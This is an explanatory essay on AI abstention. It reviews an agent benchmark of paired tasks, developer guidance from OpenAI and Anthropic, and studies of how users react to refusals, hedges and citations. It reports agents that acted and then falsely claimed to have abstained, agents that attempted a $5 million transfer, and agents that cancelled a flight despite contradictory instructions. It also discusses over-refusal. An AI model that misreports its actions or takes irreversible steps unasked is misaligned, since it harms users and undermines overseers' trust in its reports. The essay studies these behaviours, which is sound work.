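An agent that fails to abstain may do something irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task has a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that means the agent should decline or ask a question. A pair counts as correct only if the agent handles both tasks properly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

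On average, agents correctly acted on 81% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59% of the others. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, each got just over 59% of the pairs right. Gemini acted correctly more often than Claude (90.5% against 76.5%) but held back correctly less often (65.4% against 79.0%).

If half of all requests are unsafe or impossible, Claude properly handles about one fewer task than Gemini for each mistake it avoids. That number rises to about 20 if only one request in 20 is unsafe or impossible. Some of this difference may be due to limited ability rather than caution, since an agent can also fail a task by attempting it badly.

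The agents were no more careful when the stakes were higher. They declined 63% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62% of tasks that only asked for information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account and failed only because the balance was too low.

In 115 runs (2.6% of those in which the agent should have held back), the agent acted and then reported that it had abstained. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of such runs on tasks that would change something, and GPT-5.2 in about 9%. Seven models cancelled a flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An instruction to decline when unsure is of little use if the agent follows it only in its final message, so a test has to check the agent's actions as well as that message.

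### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also calls for more caution when a mistake could cause serious harm.

The ranking doesn't determine how often a model should decline to answer, because it doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Two developers could accept the same ranking even if one thinks a wrong answer is slightly worse than no answer and the other thinks it is 50 times worse.

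OpenAI also discourages needless refusals. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, the model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the drug, rather than guess ibuprofen or just reply "I can't answer that." OpenAI recommends rounding uncertain numbers or giving a range, much as Goldsmith and Koriat's students did when they chose the coarser answer.

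Anthropic also asks its models to be honest and direct. In *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, honesty includes not giving "vague or hedge-heavy answers" to avoid controversy. For factual questions, the main measure is right answers minus wrong ones. Each wrong answer cancels one right answer, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold may suit a general knowledge test, but it is far too low for a question about a drug dose.

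### How people react to "I don't know"

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate an AI system's replies, some correct and some fabricated, over 18 interactions. Depending on the group, the system never refused to answer, refused occasionally or refused often. Its refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question" or something nearly identical.

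People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. Fabricated answers ranked in between, although people rated them as less accurate than correct ones. People also didn't consider a system's answers more accurate if it sometimes refused. If a model declines selectively, users may therefore not recognize that its other answers are more reliable.

Explaining a refusal, for example by saying that the system couldn't find enough information, increased satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent. Even then, people who got occasional explained refusals were slightly less satisfied on average than people whose system never refused.

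The researchers chose the questions, so participants probably had little to lose from a false answer. Someone who took the wrong dose of a drug because of a false answer would presumably have preferred a refusal. Still, developers who train models on ratings like these may reward confabulation.

Research on courts suggests that listeners also value confidence in people. In *Role of Eyewitness Confidence in Juror Perceptions of Credibility*, Whitley and Greenberg (1986) found that an eyewitness's confidence was an important factor in how credible mock jurors found the witness. But jurors may reach the same verdict even when an expert seems to know less. In *Expert Witness Knowledge*, Parrott varied how much a forensic expert knew in a mock trial, which had statistically significant effects but was of little practical use for predicting what jurors decided.

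Concern about credibility could discourage witnesses from saying "I don't know", although neither experiment directly tested a witness who says it. Weber and Perfect note in *Why Telling a Witness That It's OK to Say They Don't Know* that witnesses rarely decline to make an identification, even when their memory is too poor to support one. They argue that witnesses need a reminder that "don't know" is an acceptable answer.

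### Hedged answers and pointers to a source

A model can hedge a doubtful answer instead of withholding it, but people may then ignore the answer, almost as if the model had declined to give one. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 84% of the time when it began with "I am sure it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between 84% and 4% is very large.

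A hedge is useful mainly if the model attaches it to wrong answers more often than to right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept an answer, but didn't make them more accurate or help them tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. But *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty.

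A model can also tell the user where to look. Robertson and colleagues recommend this, calling it "constructive abstention", but they didn't test it. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin" (a long code that a computer calculates from the word). A model that can't calculate the hash should recommend a program that can. The user loses a little time but still gets the right answer, so counting the reply as a lost answer would overstate the harm.

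Citing a source can also mislead users. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but also that citations can increase trust in answers the sources only weakly support. A citation may therefore make users less likely to check a confabulated answer.
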